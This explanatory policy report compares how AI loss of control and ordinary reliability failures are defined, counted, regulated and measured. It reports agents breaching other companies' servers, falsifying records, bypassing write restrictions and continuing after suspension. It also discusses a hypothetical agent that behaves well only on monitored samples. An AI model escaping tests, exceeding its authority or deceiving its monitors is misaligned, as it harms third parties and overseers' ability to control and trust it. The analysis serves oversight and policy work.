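1. Software collects posts from the social network X that mention AI models and suspicious behaviour, and that include an image or a link to a shared chat.
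2. A language model discards posts that are clearly irrelevant.
3. A more detailed scoring stage assesses the evidence in the posts that remain.
4. The researchers remove duplicates, so that several posts about one event count once.

Of 3.39 million posts from October 2025 to March 2026, 183,420 passed the first screening. These yielded 698 distinct incidents, an average of about 116 a month. The monthly count rose almost fivefold over the period.

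The project's name suggests something more serious than most of what it records. It counts any case with clear evidence of scheming or related behaviour, as Eastern Eye reports, and the July cases ranged from minor rule-breaking to lying to users and evading requirements for human approval. The purchasing agent that split its order could qualify if the manager posted a screenshot, but the one that bought the wrong bearings would not. The Observatory is thus closer to a count of unauthorised and deceptive actions than of losses of control in Bengio and colleagues' sense. The researchers called the deceptions in their first set largely "low-stakes", according to Common Dreams, and value them as early signs of more serious behaviour.

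The July figure is also a count, not a rate. The Observatory counts posts that show evidence of odd AI behaviour and pass its filters, but it doesn't have the number of times people used AI systems that month. If people gave agents 40% more work from June to July and became 40% more likely to post about misbehaviour, the count would almost double (1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96) even if the agents behaved exactly as before. The increase in posting is plausible for July, when the Hugging Face attack was in the news.

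The count can also miss incidents. People can't post about deception they never notice, and many firms would not publish an embarrassing failure. None of the incidents in AISI's or Anthropic's tests came from a user's screenshot. A rising count could therefore understate the problem as easily as exaggerate it.

The reports are still useful for finding kinds of behaviour that laboratory tests have missed, and a large, lasting rise in their number would be a reason to investigate. To learn whether agents are getting worse, researchers would need to apply the same definition of an incident each month to logs from a known number of sessions, and developers hold most of those logs.

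## Do incident-reporting laws catch both kinds?

Developers hold most of the logs, so outsiders depend heavily on what the law makes developers report. Three American states require reports of a few extreme events, including some losses of control but no ordinary errors. EU law requires reports of serious harm, whether it came from an error or from a system that nobody could stop. Neither approach clearly covers an agent that breaks out of a test without doing serious harm, as several did in 2026.

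### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 apply to developers of "frontier models", which are general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must report any "critical safety incident". AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the California text, and both the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* use the same definition. It has four limbs, any one of which is enough:

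1. Unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), or unauthorised changing or copying of them, results in death or bodily injury.
2. A "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This counts only outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and only if it demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

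A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also be doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

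The first three limbs require actual harm. One injured person is enough for the third, loss of control, but none of the laws defines that term. Suppose a frontier model operates the crane in the repair firm's workshop. If it misjudges a load and drops it on a worker's foot, it has made an error, and its developer probably has nothing to report. If the load falls because the crane kept moving after someone pressed the stop button, the developer may have to report the same injury as a loss of control. Both accidents would count as loss of control under the broad definition in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but neither would under the strict definition that Bengio and colleagues use, because somebody could cut the power.

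The state laws do not require an error to be reported just because it causes great harm. If a model's mistaken medical advice killed 60 people, the death toll would pass the threshold for a catastrophe, but the model would not have helped with a weapon, evaded anyone's control or done what the law calls murder. The laws therefore leave out ordinary unreliability altogether, and they also leave out bias.

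The deadlines differ more than the definition does.

| State | In effect from | Deadline | What starts the clock |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 1 January 2026 | 15 days | The developer discovers the incident |
| New York | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so |
| Illinois | 1 January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred |

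In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Illinois will also require large developers to publish a safety framework and hire an independent auditor each year, but only from 2028.

According to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), Governor Kathy Hochul wanted New York to adopt California's 15-day deadline and require reports only of confirmed incidents. The legislature secured the shorter deadline and the test of reasonable belief. That test especially matters for control failures, because a developer can see that an agent is somewhere it shouldn't be well before understanding why. Without the test, a developer could delay its report by continuing to investigate. But the developer must still believe that the event is one of the four types the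 law covers, and the shorter deadline does not broaden those types.

The reports are brief, giving the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a short description. The states keep them confidential but must publish anonymised totals, from January 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. In New York, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

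Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. Their safety frameworks must cover the risk of a model circumventing oversight, so a breakout that nobody had to report as an incident could still appear in one of these summaries. The developer decides how much weight to give it.

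### The EU asks what harm followed

The EU definition starts from the outcome. Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU legal obligations that protect fundamental rights
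- serious harm to property or the environment.

Under this definition, the reason the crane dropped its load doesn't matter. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* counts even a temporary impairment of a body structure as possible serious harm to health, so a broken foot could qualify whether the model miscalculated the weight or kept going after someone pressed the stop button. A company only has to establish what the system did and what harm resulted under the EU definition, whereas in California it has to classify the failure before it knows whether to report it.

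Two articles set reporting duties based on the definition. Article 73 requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the national authority that supervises the market. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure or is a "widespread infringement", which broadly means unlawful harm across several member states. Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the AI Office "without undue delay".

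The Commission's draft guidance on Article 73 describes a malfunction as a failure of any function to perform as intended, or of a system to meet the performance stated in its technical documentation. Its examples of incidents and malfunctions are misclassifications, significant drops in accuracy, temporary downtime and unexpected behaviour. The first two are reliability failures, and unexpected behaviour could include an agent that exceeds its authority. All of these are reportable only if they lead to one of the four listed harms.

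The harm can come through a human decision. In one of the draft's examples, a system analyses a medical image incorrectly, a physician relies on the analysis, and the wrong treatment harms the patient. But the draft excludes harm caused by users' own unexpected errors or by uses that nobody could reasonably have foreseen.

No final version of this guidance seems to have appeared by early December. The European Commission's consultation on the draft closed on 7 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission closes consultation on draft guidance on Article 73* (2025), and the Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists the guidance among the documents it planned to develop during 2026.

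It is also unclear how much Article 73 requires today. Hunton's *European Commission opens consultation on EU AI Act serious incident guidance* says it was due to apply from August 2026. The Digital Omnibus then postponed obligations in sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but the postponed sections include the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. The duty to report may therefore cover few systems until December 2027.

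General-purpose models are difficult to cover because the definition of a serious incident in Article 3(49) refers to AI systems, whereas Article 55 concerns the models inside them. The draft guidance leaves the matter to the Code of Practice and to separate Commission guidelines. Those guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but are not binding, according to Fischer and Presta (2026) in *AI Goes Off Script*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* identifies a deeper mismatch between the Act as a whole, which is about risk, and its definition of a serious incident, which covers only harm that has already happened. A hospital can wait for a scanner to harm someone before reporting it as unsafe, but waiting makes less sense for a systemic risk, because the AI Office needs to hear about it early to prevent the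 harm.

### Three cases under both regimes

Suppose an AI system classifies a patient as low risk, and the doctor misses an illness she would otherwise have found. No state law requires a report, because none of the four limbs covers a mistaken classification. In the EU, the error is a serious incident if the patient suffers serious harm, and the draft guidance uses almost the same example. Medical devices are a large exception. Their providers have to report only breaches of fundamental rights under Article 73, while medical device law deals with physical harm. Many diagnostic tools are medical devices, so their errors would go to medical regulators and might never appear in the AI Act's incident records.

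**A biased hiring system.** A recruitment tool rejects qualified women, and the employer considers only the applicants who pass. The state laws again require no report. The draft EU guidance lists a tool that excludes candidates because of their gender or ethnicity as a reportable breach of fundamental rights, but adds that only infringements that significantly interfere with those rights "on a large scale" should be reportable. A tool that shuts women out at hundreds of companies would clearly qualify, but one that moves them a few places down the list at one small firm might not, even if it broke equality law. The provider may also take a long time to notice the pattern, and the 15 days begin only once it does.

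**An agent that leaves its test environment.** The obvious example is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers but injured nobody. Shortly after the attack became public, Arnold and Llerena (2026) applied the state definition to it in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. California's was the only one of the three laws in force at the time. Three parts of the definition did not apply because the attack had not caused the harm they require, so only the part covering deception could still apply.

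Arnold and Llerena divided that limb into three elements and found each of them uncertain:

- *Did the models deceive their developer?* They bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but they may only have been using every available means to finish the task. In July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide anything. The falsified records that METR later found make the case for deception somewhat stronger.
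- *Did it happen outside a test designed to elicit it?* Arguably it did. OpenAI had designed the test to draw out hacking skills inside a closed environment, not a real attack on another company.
- *Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?* Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest element to satisfy. A cyberattack without human oversight is one of the listed kinds of conduct, but it is a long way from copied code and passwords to 50 casualties or a billion dollars in damage.

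OpenAI could therefore have decided in good faith that it had nothing to report to California. Fischer and Presta concluded at the end of November that no breakout so far had clearly met the state's definition.

The EU definition fits the attack barely better. The attack caused no death, irreversible disruption or obviously serious damage to property. If the copied data included personal information, a lawyer could argue that the attack infringed a fundamental right, but the Commission's narrow reading of that clause would probably exclude it. The best argument for a duty to report relies on the non-binding guidelines about cybersecurity breaches.

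| Case | State laws | EU, high-risk systems | EU, most capable models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical error with serious harm | Not reportable: an error fits none of the limbs | Reportable, unless the system is a medical device | Reportable if the incident involves such a model |
| Hiring tool that excludes women | Not reportable | Reportable if large-scale | Reportable if the incident involves such a model and is large-scale |
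| Agent that escapes a test without listed harm | Doubtful: only the deception limb could apply | Not reportable | Disputed |

The repair firm's purchasing agent would not trigger a report anywhere, whether it bought the wrong bearings, split an order or kept buying after its suspension. That seems right for such small events. But the table also shows that developers have the weakest legal duty to report the failures from which the public could learn most about whether people can control advanced agents.

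### What the AI Office has done so far

The companies have reported more than the definitions clearly require. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their summer incidents before making them public, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). OpenAI also reported an earlier episode in May, described in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover*. Thousands of its agents, which were allowed to read a German programmers' wiki but not write on it, got around the restriction and posted about 18,000 messages. The episode does not clearly involve any of the four listed harms, but a Commission spokesman said it was "not the first time that control over AI agents has been lost". He was using the idea of lost control much more loosely than most of the official definitions allow.

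But voluntary reporting is uneven. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and did so only after a newspaper asked about it.

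The AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, according to Constantin's (2026) *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, which cites Euronews. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that such requests come before any formal proceedings, and that the Office can evaluate a model itself if the answers are inadequate. The companies' replies arrived on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*.

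As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had opened no formal proceedings and found no breach. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reports that the Commission plans to open proceedings in December or January. The Commission says only that it is assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A fine could reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

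The main legal dispute is whether the Act applies to tests at all. Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack* explains that the Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that a Commission official has proposed a compromise. The Commission will not enforce the rules during testing, but it considers that they apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, an escape brings the developer under the Act at the moment it loses track of its agent. Several lawyers reject this interpretation, and a court may have to settle the question.

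Bloomberg's sources suggest that the Commission may treat the incidents as failures to assess risk during internal research. If so, the case would test the EU's rules on assessing systemic risk more than its rules on reporting incidents, and it could end without anyone deciding whether the Hugging Face attack was a serious incident.

### Should reports depend on what people would learn?

Arnold and Llerena argue that the state laws set the wrong trigger. They say governments need reports of what only the developer knows, since a government would hardly need a special report to learn that an AI system had killed 50 people. They would therefore require developers to report information that is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. Their candidates are unexpected events, signs of advanced capability in dangerous fields such as biology and hacking, and failures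 of safety or security measures.

Under this proposal, loss of control would be enough to require a report, but a report could also be required without it. A developer that lost control of a model would have to report it even if nobody was hurt. But a developer could not stay silent merely because its lawyers doubted that an event counted as loss of control or deception. This is partly because current laws make the developer decide whether an agent deceived anyone before reporting, when investigators need details about the agent's instructions, surroundings and logs to know that, and reporting is meant to obtain those details.

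This approach also removes the need to sort each failure into a category. Both an unexpected pattern of dangerous medical errors and a model's escape from a sandbox might qualify for reporting. Most errors would still go unreported, though, because language models are already known to make things up.

There are also good reasons for narrow triggers. In its draft guidance, the Commission argues that without them authorities would receive a stream of reports that require no action. The many minor cases collected by the Loss of Control Observatory suggest that this could happen with reports of unauthorised actions. A broad rule would also have to specify what counts as one incident. For example, one report on the whole attack on Hugging Face would have been more useful than a separate report on each agent involved.

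Cost also matters, especially for smaller companies, which California's legislature said it wanted to avoid burdening. According to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025), SB 53 is the milder successor to a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, so a wider duty might not have become law. A short report costs little to write, but finding incidents may be expensive. Hardwareluxx reports that Anthropic went through more than 140,000 test runs to find three in which Claude had entered other organisations' systems, or about one in 47,000. If the duty begins only when a developer discovers an incident, developers can comply most cheaply by not looking for any. Arnold and Llerena recognise this problem and want minimum standards for the underlying risk assessments.

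Arnold and Llerena's proposal is weakest on legal certainty. A company that faces a fine of $1 million needs to know in advance what it must report, but under the standard "likely to change people's understanding" it would have to predict other people's reactions. A developer that had long expected its agents to escape could also use the standard as an excuse not to report an escape, by saying that it learned nothing new. Arnold and Llerena would let a regulator turn the principle into specific rules and revise them as people learn more. That would help considerably, because the regulator would judge what is informative and the developer would only have to follow a list. However, narrow rules are not always clear either, as the uncertainty over the deception limb shows.

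Keeping the first report short would remove much of the conflict. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice while the developer is still dealing with an incident, with details to follow later or on request. They would also allow periodic and anonymised reports for less urgent events and keep narrow triggers for more burdensome disclosures. A regulator could require the first notice for events that can be confirmed from logs, such as a model entering an outside system without permission or continuing to run after an order to stop. Nobody would have to prove deception, estimate the chance of a catastrophe or wait for an injury before reporting. The FRONTIER Act in the US House of Representatives partly follows this approach, since its loss-of-control trigger does not require harm.

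No single reporting trigger will suit every purpose. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) observes that existing proposals conflict in their policy goals as well as their design. A system meant to hold companies responsible for harm can reasonably require reports only after the harm occurs, but an early-warning system needs reports before then. Although the state laws are intended to give early warning, their triggers are mostly suited to holding companies responsible.

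California has no routine way to correct this. Its Department of Technology must review several of SB 53's definitions every year, including "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident". New York has more room to adapt. The RAISE Act creates an office that can make rules, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and from 2028 the office's annual report must include any changes to the law that it recommends.

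## What is lost when the two are merged?

Merging loss of control with operational reliability may seem simpler than separating them, because sorting failures by type causes a lot of trouble for reporting laws. People already merge the two risks in three ways, some more damaging than others.

The mildest way to merge the two risks is to put every malfunction under one heading. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" did this in 2016 with the term "accidents", and the International AI Safety Report still groups reliability and loss of control as malfunctions. A shared heading does little harm as long as the entries beneath it stay separate. The White House accord's promise that technology will behave "as intended" doesn't distinguish between the two risks.

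Another way to merge the two categories is to define loss of control so broadly that it includes ordinary errors, as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill does. This keeps the term, but someone reading a report of a "loss-of-control scenario" can no longer tell much about what happened.

The third is to use one measurement for both risks. This is harder to spot, because a company can give each risk its own chapter and still judge one by a test that mostly measures the other.

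### xAI's test of dishonest answers

xAI, which develops the Grok models, came close to this. Its *Risk Management Framework* (xAI, 2025), issued in August, covered malicious use and loss of control, but set only one numerical limit for loss of control. A model could be released only if its dishonesty rate on the MASK test was below 50%. MASK compares the answer a model gives when asked a question neutrally with the answer it gives when pressed to lie.

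xAI explained why it measured honesty. It considered exact scenarios of losing control speculative and hard to specify. Many of them also assume abilities, such as breaking into computers, that the company was already tracking under malicious use. It therefore looked at a model's tendencies, and thought that deception and sycophancy might make a loss of control more likely. It planned to add limits based on other tests, and acknowledged that a model might behave differently if it recognised a test.

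This reasoning has some force, because people will struggle to supervise an agent that lies about its work. MASK also suits the purpose better than a hallucination rate would, because it separates lying from being wrong. It does not count a model as dishonest for giving the same false answer with and without pressure.

Still, a dishonesty rate leaves out most of what control means. The purchasing agent that kept ordering after its suspension could get a perfect score if it truthfully listed every order when asked, while an agent that lied in 60% of its answers but stopped whenever the manager told it to would fail. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a blog post, objects that MASK has "almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment". That slightly overstates the case, since deception could help a system escape control, but honesty in a question-and-answer test is weak evidence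 of how an agent will use a password.

About a week after publishing the framework, xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, according to the same post. xAI argued that the model was weaker than Grok 4 in dangerous fields, and that the MASK result was no serious concern because xAI did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant. That may be a fair point about MASK, but a coding agent runs commands and changes files, so an unauthorised action by one can do more damage than a chatbot's lie. The framework had no other numerical limit for loss of control, so xAI was relying on its own judgement once it had set the MASK result aside.

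xAI (2025) reissued the document on 31 December as a *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework*, which still covered the same two risks and promised quantitative thresholds. The current version, from xAI (2026), took effect on 30 June. It adopts the EU Code's definition of loss of control. Its passages on loss of control no longer mention MASK or a limit on dishonesty. xAI now refers to behavioural evaluations, simulated deployments in closed environments and monitoring after release, though it still trains its models against deception and sycophancy.

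These methods fit the risk much better, but the passages give no figure for an acceptable result. The best argument for a single crude measure is that people can check it. Outsiders could tell that Grok Code Fast 1 had exceeded the old limit because xAI had published it.

### Frequent moderate harms and rare extreme ones

Merging the two risks makes it harder to set priorities. When harms are frequent and moderate, a company can try a fix and see within weeks whether losses fall. A rare, extreme harm requires a decision before the first case, when there is no record to learn from.

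Suppose a company's AI systems make 10,000 errors a year, costing £1,000 each. They also have a one-in-1,000 chance each year of a loss of control that would cost £10 billion. Each risk has an expected cost of £10 million a year. If the company enters them in its accounts as a single £20 million risk called "AI malfunctions", halving either one looks equally good. But the errors cost about £10 million every year, while there is a 99% chance that no loss of control happens in a decade. A manager whose bonus depends on recorded losses would have an incentive to spend the entire safety budget on errors.

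When the two categories are merged, the risk that gets neglected may be the more common one. TechTarget, a trade publication, argues that policymakers respond fastest to AI risks that fit existing security frameworks, because those risks are easier to identify and assign, while fairness and accountability are addressed later. If a government had a single budget for AI failures and gave it to its security agency, very little of the money might go toward fixing biased hiring tools.

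The best argument for merging the two categories is that someone has to compare the risks anyway, because money is limited. Separate lists make it easy to avoid asking whether more money would do more good elsewhere. This argument is right, and a common scale helps, as long as the estimate for each risk stays visible.

### How 272 experts rated the risks

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) puts 24 AI risks on one scale but keeps them separate. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the University of Queensland questioned 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025, using the Delphi method. In this method, participants answer in several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing each other's anonymous answers and reasons.

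For each risk within their expertise, the experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that current practice continues, then assuming that companies and governments take pragmatic, cost-effective precautions. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or global systemic oppression.

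Three of the 24 risks bear most directly on the distinction: AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, a lack of capability or robustness, and unfair discrimination. For AI pursuing its own goals, the experts put the chance of catastrophe at about 17% if current practice continues and 9% with precautions. Their estimates for the other two were both between 5% and 10% with precautions, so the estimates for conflicting goals and for a lack of capability or robustness differed by at most four percentage points. None of the three was among the five risks with the highest average severity, which scored from 3.44 to 3.49 out of 5.

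False information shows why one ranking is not enough. Saeri and colleagues define this risk as systems inadvertently producing or spreading incorrect or deceptive information, so it includes hallucination. It ranked fifth for average severity, ahead of AI pursuing its own goals, but the experts gave it a lower chance of catastrophe, 12.8% compared with about 17%. A government would start with false information if it wanted to reduce average harm, but with misaligned goals if it wanted to avoid the worst outcome. The difference in the chance of catastrophe could be noise, however, because the 95% confidence interval for false information runs from 8.9% to 18.1%, which includes 17%.

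Individual experts also differed on how likely and how severe harm would be. Assuming current practice continued, one expert on discrimination gave 70 points to substantial harm, 30 to severe harm and none to catastrophe. Some experts thought harm from misaligned goals was unlikely but could quickly become catastrophic. Another expected many narrow systems to do smaller amounts of economic and social damage.

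The responsibility ratings differ little between the risks. The median expert rated developers of general-purpose AI as highly or primarily responsible for nearly all 24 risks, and gave governments, regulators and standards bodies similar ratings for most. People affected by AI were mostly rated as minimally or moderately responsible, although they were among the most vulnerable.

In their written comments, the experts divided responsibility more finely. One thought governance bodies were responsible for misaligned goals because only they could efficiently slow the race between developers. Another gave the main responsibility for robustness to the company that deploys a system, because it has to match the system to a suitable use, but said developers should explain the system's limits. The experts disagreed about discrimination. One compared AI users to people who commit crimes with knives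 and did not want to blame the manufacturer. Another gave much of the responsibility to infrastructure providers, because developers often just turn on a provider's bias detector and trust it.

The ratings may have hidden such differences because the survey asked for only one responsibility score. According to the team's summary, MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, that score covered who ought to lead, who has the skills and resources, and who contributes to the harm. A regulator might have a strong duty to act on misaligned goals but few of the skills, and a developer might have the skills but little commercial reason to use them.

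### What the ratings can support

Saeri and colleagues did not ask experts which precautions would work, or whether the same ones would work for each risk. This limits the study's support for merging the two categories, even if experts expect similar odds of catastrophe with precautions and hold the same organisations responsible.

A panel like this can show how informed people rank risks, why, and where they disagree, but its probabilities for unprecedented events are opinions rather than measured frequencies. Saeri and colleagues note that experts in a field often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than people with a record of accurate forecasting do. Those who volunteer for such a survey may also be more worried than their colleagues. Estimates from forecasting tournaments are only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but they are for far worse catastrophes, such as 800 million deaths,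 so they are hard to compare with the panel's.

Comparisons between risks are also less reliable because the groups of experts who rated them only partly overlapped. Of the 272 experts, 125 claimed expertise in AI pursuing its own goals, 127 in robustness and 100 in unfair discrimination. If the specialists in one field are more pessimistic than those in another, their risk will look worse. The severity scale also puts a million deaths and global oppression at the same level of harm, which not everyone would accept.

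The experts did not rate loss of control as its own category either. Part of it falls under AI pursuing its own goals and part under "dangerous capabilities", which include deception and self-proliferation. They gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe if current practice continued, but the two risks overlap, so their percentages can't be added. Despite careful definitions, the experts did not fully separate errors from misalignment. One expert's example of an AI system pursuing its own goal was a coding agent that deleted a table from a live database, which could have been a simple mistake. Another expert listed sycophancy as a failure of robustness.

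The answers also predate the agent breakouts of 2026. Those incidents might have raised the ratings for misaligned goals or convinced some experts that developers can contain such agents before they do serious harm.

### Better accuracy does not restore the power to stop

Merging the categories can also lead people to choose the wrong remedy. Suppose the repair firm records two complaints about its purchasing agent as "AI malfunction": the agent buys the wrong bearings, and it keeps ordering after a manager suspends it. The firm installs a better model and corrects its parts catalogue, and wrong orders fall from 4% to 1%. The malfunction rate improves, but the message that suspends the agent still does not reach it, so the agent continues to order parts while suspended.

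People can also make the opposite mistake and assume that a system they can control is reliable. A stop button that always works would not make a recruitment tool fair. Andrew Gamino-Cheong, whose company Trustible sells AI governance software and who took part in the Delphi study, made a similar point about security to TechTarget. He said that even if a model resisted every attack and leaked no data, it could still be wrong to give it a pile of CVs and ask whom to hire.

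Other practitioners want less separation. Tina Paikeday, who oversees responsible AI at the recruitment technology company Findem, told TechTarget that keeping security and responsible AI "siloed is a liability", because failures of either kind damage trust and can break the law. She has a point about organisation, since two teams that never speak may install separate monitoring systems and leave a gap between them.

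Some remedies address both loss of control and operational failure. Stix and colleagues advise organisations to ask first whether a system will be used in a high-stakes setting, such as critical infrastructure, and whether one failure could spread through connected systems. The answers matter whether the trouble starts with a misaligned goal or a software fault. They also call for emergency plans that are easy to carry out, which would help in either case.

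A remedy shared by both kinds of failure still needs a separate check for each. A manager who approves every large purchase will catch an order for the wrong bearings only if she reads the part number, and she will catch a large order split into smaller ones only if the system adds them together.

### A combined score that improves while control gets worse

A single score can also rise while one of its parts gets worse. Suppose the firm compares its old agent with a new one on 1,000 orders each, counting wrong orders and unauthorised purchases. No order has both faults, and the numbers are invented.

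| | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong orders | 60 | 30 |
| Unauthorised purchases | 2 | 10 |
| Orders without a fault | 938 | 960 |
| Combined score | 93.8% | 96.0% |

The combined score improves by more than two points even though unauthorised purchases have risen fivefold, because the large fall in ordinary errors outweighs the smaller rise in breaches. A single score might have hidden a similar trade-off, between persistence and staying within authority, in GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided not to release.

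Defenders of combined scores can reply that the firm has only one decision to make, whether to switch agents, so it has to weigh the two faults against each other. It could count each unauthorised purchase as *w* wrong orders, which gives the old agent a total of 60 + 2*w* and the new agent a total of 30 + 10*w*. The new agent is worse whenever *w* is above 3.75, so a firm that thinks an unauthorised purchase is five times as bad as a wrong order should keep the old agent.

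Weighting solves the problem if people agree on the weight and it stays the same from case to case, but neither is likely. An unauthorised purchase may be a box of screws or a contract that binds the firm for years. The firm would do better to show both counts and limit unauthorised purchases to, for example, three per 1,000 orders, regardless of any gain in accuracy. Setting the limit would also take judgement, but everyone could see what the limit was.

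Measuring rare events also takes larger samples. Even if both agents made unauthorised purchases at the same true rate, twelve cases would split this unevenly about 4% of the time. The firm has reason to worry but should run more tests, which it would not know to do if it saw only the combined score.

### Crying wolf

Finally, merging the two categories makes warnings less effective. Stix and colleagues describe false alarms about lesser events as "crying wolf". They think policymakers may come to see the whole subject as remote and speculative, and may then fail to recognise real early signs of loss of control.

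When the two categories are merged, reviewers can miss unauthorised actions among ordinary errors. Suppose monitoring software raises 1,000 alerts a month and labels them all "loss of control", but 990 concern ordinary errors and ten concern unauthorised actions. A reviewer who has time to read 100 alerts, picked at random, will see only one of the ten on average. If the software sorts the alerts correctly, she can read all ten and still have time for 90 of the others. With the merged label, she may also read fewer alerts over time, because she learns that "loss of control" nearly always means an ordinary error.

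Legislators have even less time than the reviewer, so the fear is plausible, though Stix and colleagues present it as a possibility, not something they have observed. So far, publicity about agents that exceeded their limits seems to have increased official interest. The European Commission's inquiries followed incidents that would not count as loss of control under the strictest definitions.

A strong argument against reserving "loss of control" for irreversible disasters is that small incidents may be the only warning people get. By the time the term applied, it would be too late to warn anyone. Under the International AI Safety Report's definition, the attack on Hugging Face was a reliability problem. An official who heard only that label might have mistaken the attack for another case of a chatbot inventing facts.

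Lesser breaches therefore need their own name, such as the "unauthorised actions" in Singapore's guidance on agents. The scale from Stix and colleagues sorts failures by size rather than kind, so it does not quite supply one. If deviations, its lowest category, doubled in a month, a firm would still have to find out whether its agent was making more mistakes or breaching its limits more often.

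## What is lost when the two are kept apart?

Giving each kind of failure its own name makes it easier to choose a test or a remedy. But it can also wrongly suggest that the failures always have separate causes and that separate people can always deal with them. An ordinary mistake in a monitor can cause people to lose control of a system, and people may supervise a system less once it makes fewer mistakes. An organisation can also neglect a risk because it believes someone else is handling it.

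### How a mistake can become a loss of control

The most detailed account of this overlap uses the methods of Leveson, who had herself argued for separating safety from reliability. In December 2025, Barrett and colleagues applied her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), and the matching method for finding hazards, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), to systems that contain AI.

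They describe control as a loop with four parts. A human controller gives an order, and an actuator carries it out, for example by installing a software update. The order changes the controlled process, which contains the AI. A sensor reports the result to the controller, who chooses the next order based on a mental picture of how the AI behaves. If that picture is wrong, the next order may be wrong even when every other part of the loop works.

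An STPA analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the conditions that could lead to them, and then draws the control loop. Next, the analyst looks for commands that would be unsafe because they are missing, unnecessary, badly timed or in force for the wrong length of time, and then traces what could cause each one. The manager at the repair firm, for example, might fail to suspend a faulty purchasing agent, suspend a good one, act too late, or end a suspension too early. STPA also covers commands that are given but not carried out, as in variant C, where the agent keeps placing orders after its suspension.

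Barrett and colleagues work through a hypothetical case in which an intelligence agency uses an AI agent to read suspects' chats and flag bomb plots. Staff check samples of both flagged and unflagged conversations. In one scenario the person checking the samples miscalculates the agent's error rates, so staff make the wrong correction or none at all. Some invented numbers show how this could happen:

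1. Ten of 10,000 conversations contain real plots. The agent flags 100 conversations, including six of the plots, and misses the other four.
2. The checker reads 50 flagged and 50 unflagged conversations. About 47 of the flagged ones are false alarms. There is only a 2% chance that the unflagged sample contains any of the four missed plots.
3. She concludes that the agent raises too many alarms and misses nothing.
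4. Staff make the agent less sensitive, and it now misses seven plots.
5. The next sample contains fewer false alarms and, very probably, no missed plots, so the change looks like a success.

The agent accepted every update, and staff could have switched it off at any time. But a statistical mistake led them to steer it away from the result they wanted.

In another scenario, the agent predicts which conversations staff will sample and behaves well only on those. The controller again sees a reassuring sample, this time because of deception. The agency can guard against both problems by comparing the agent's flags with what it learns about bomb plots from other sources.

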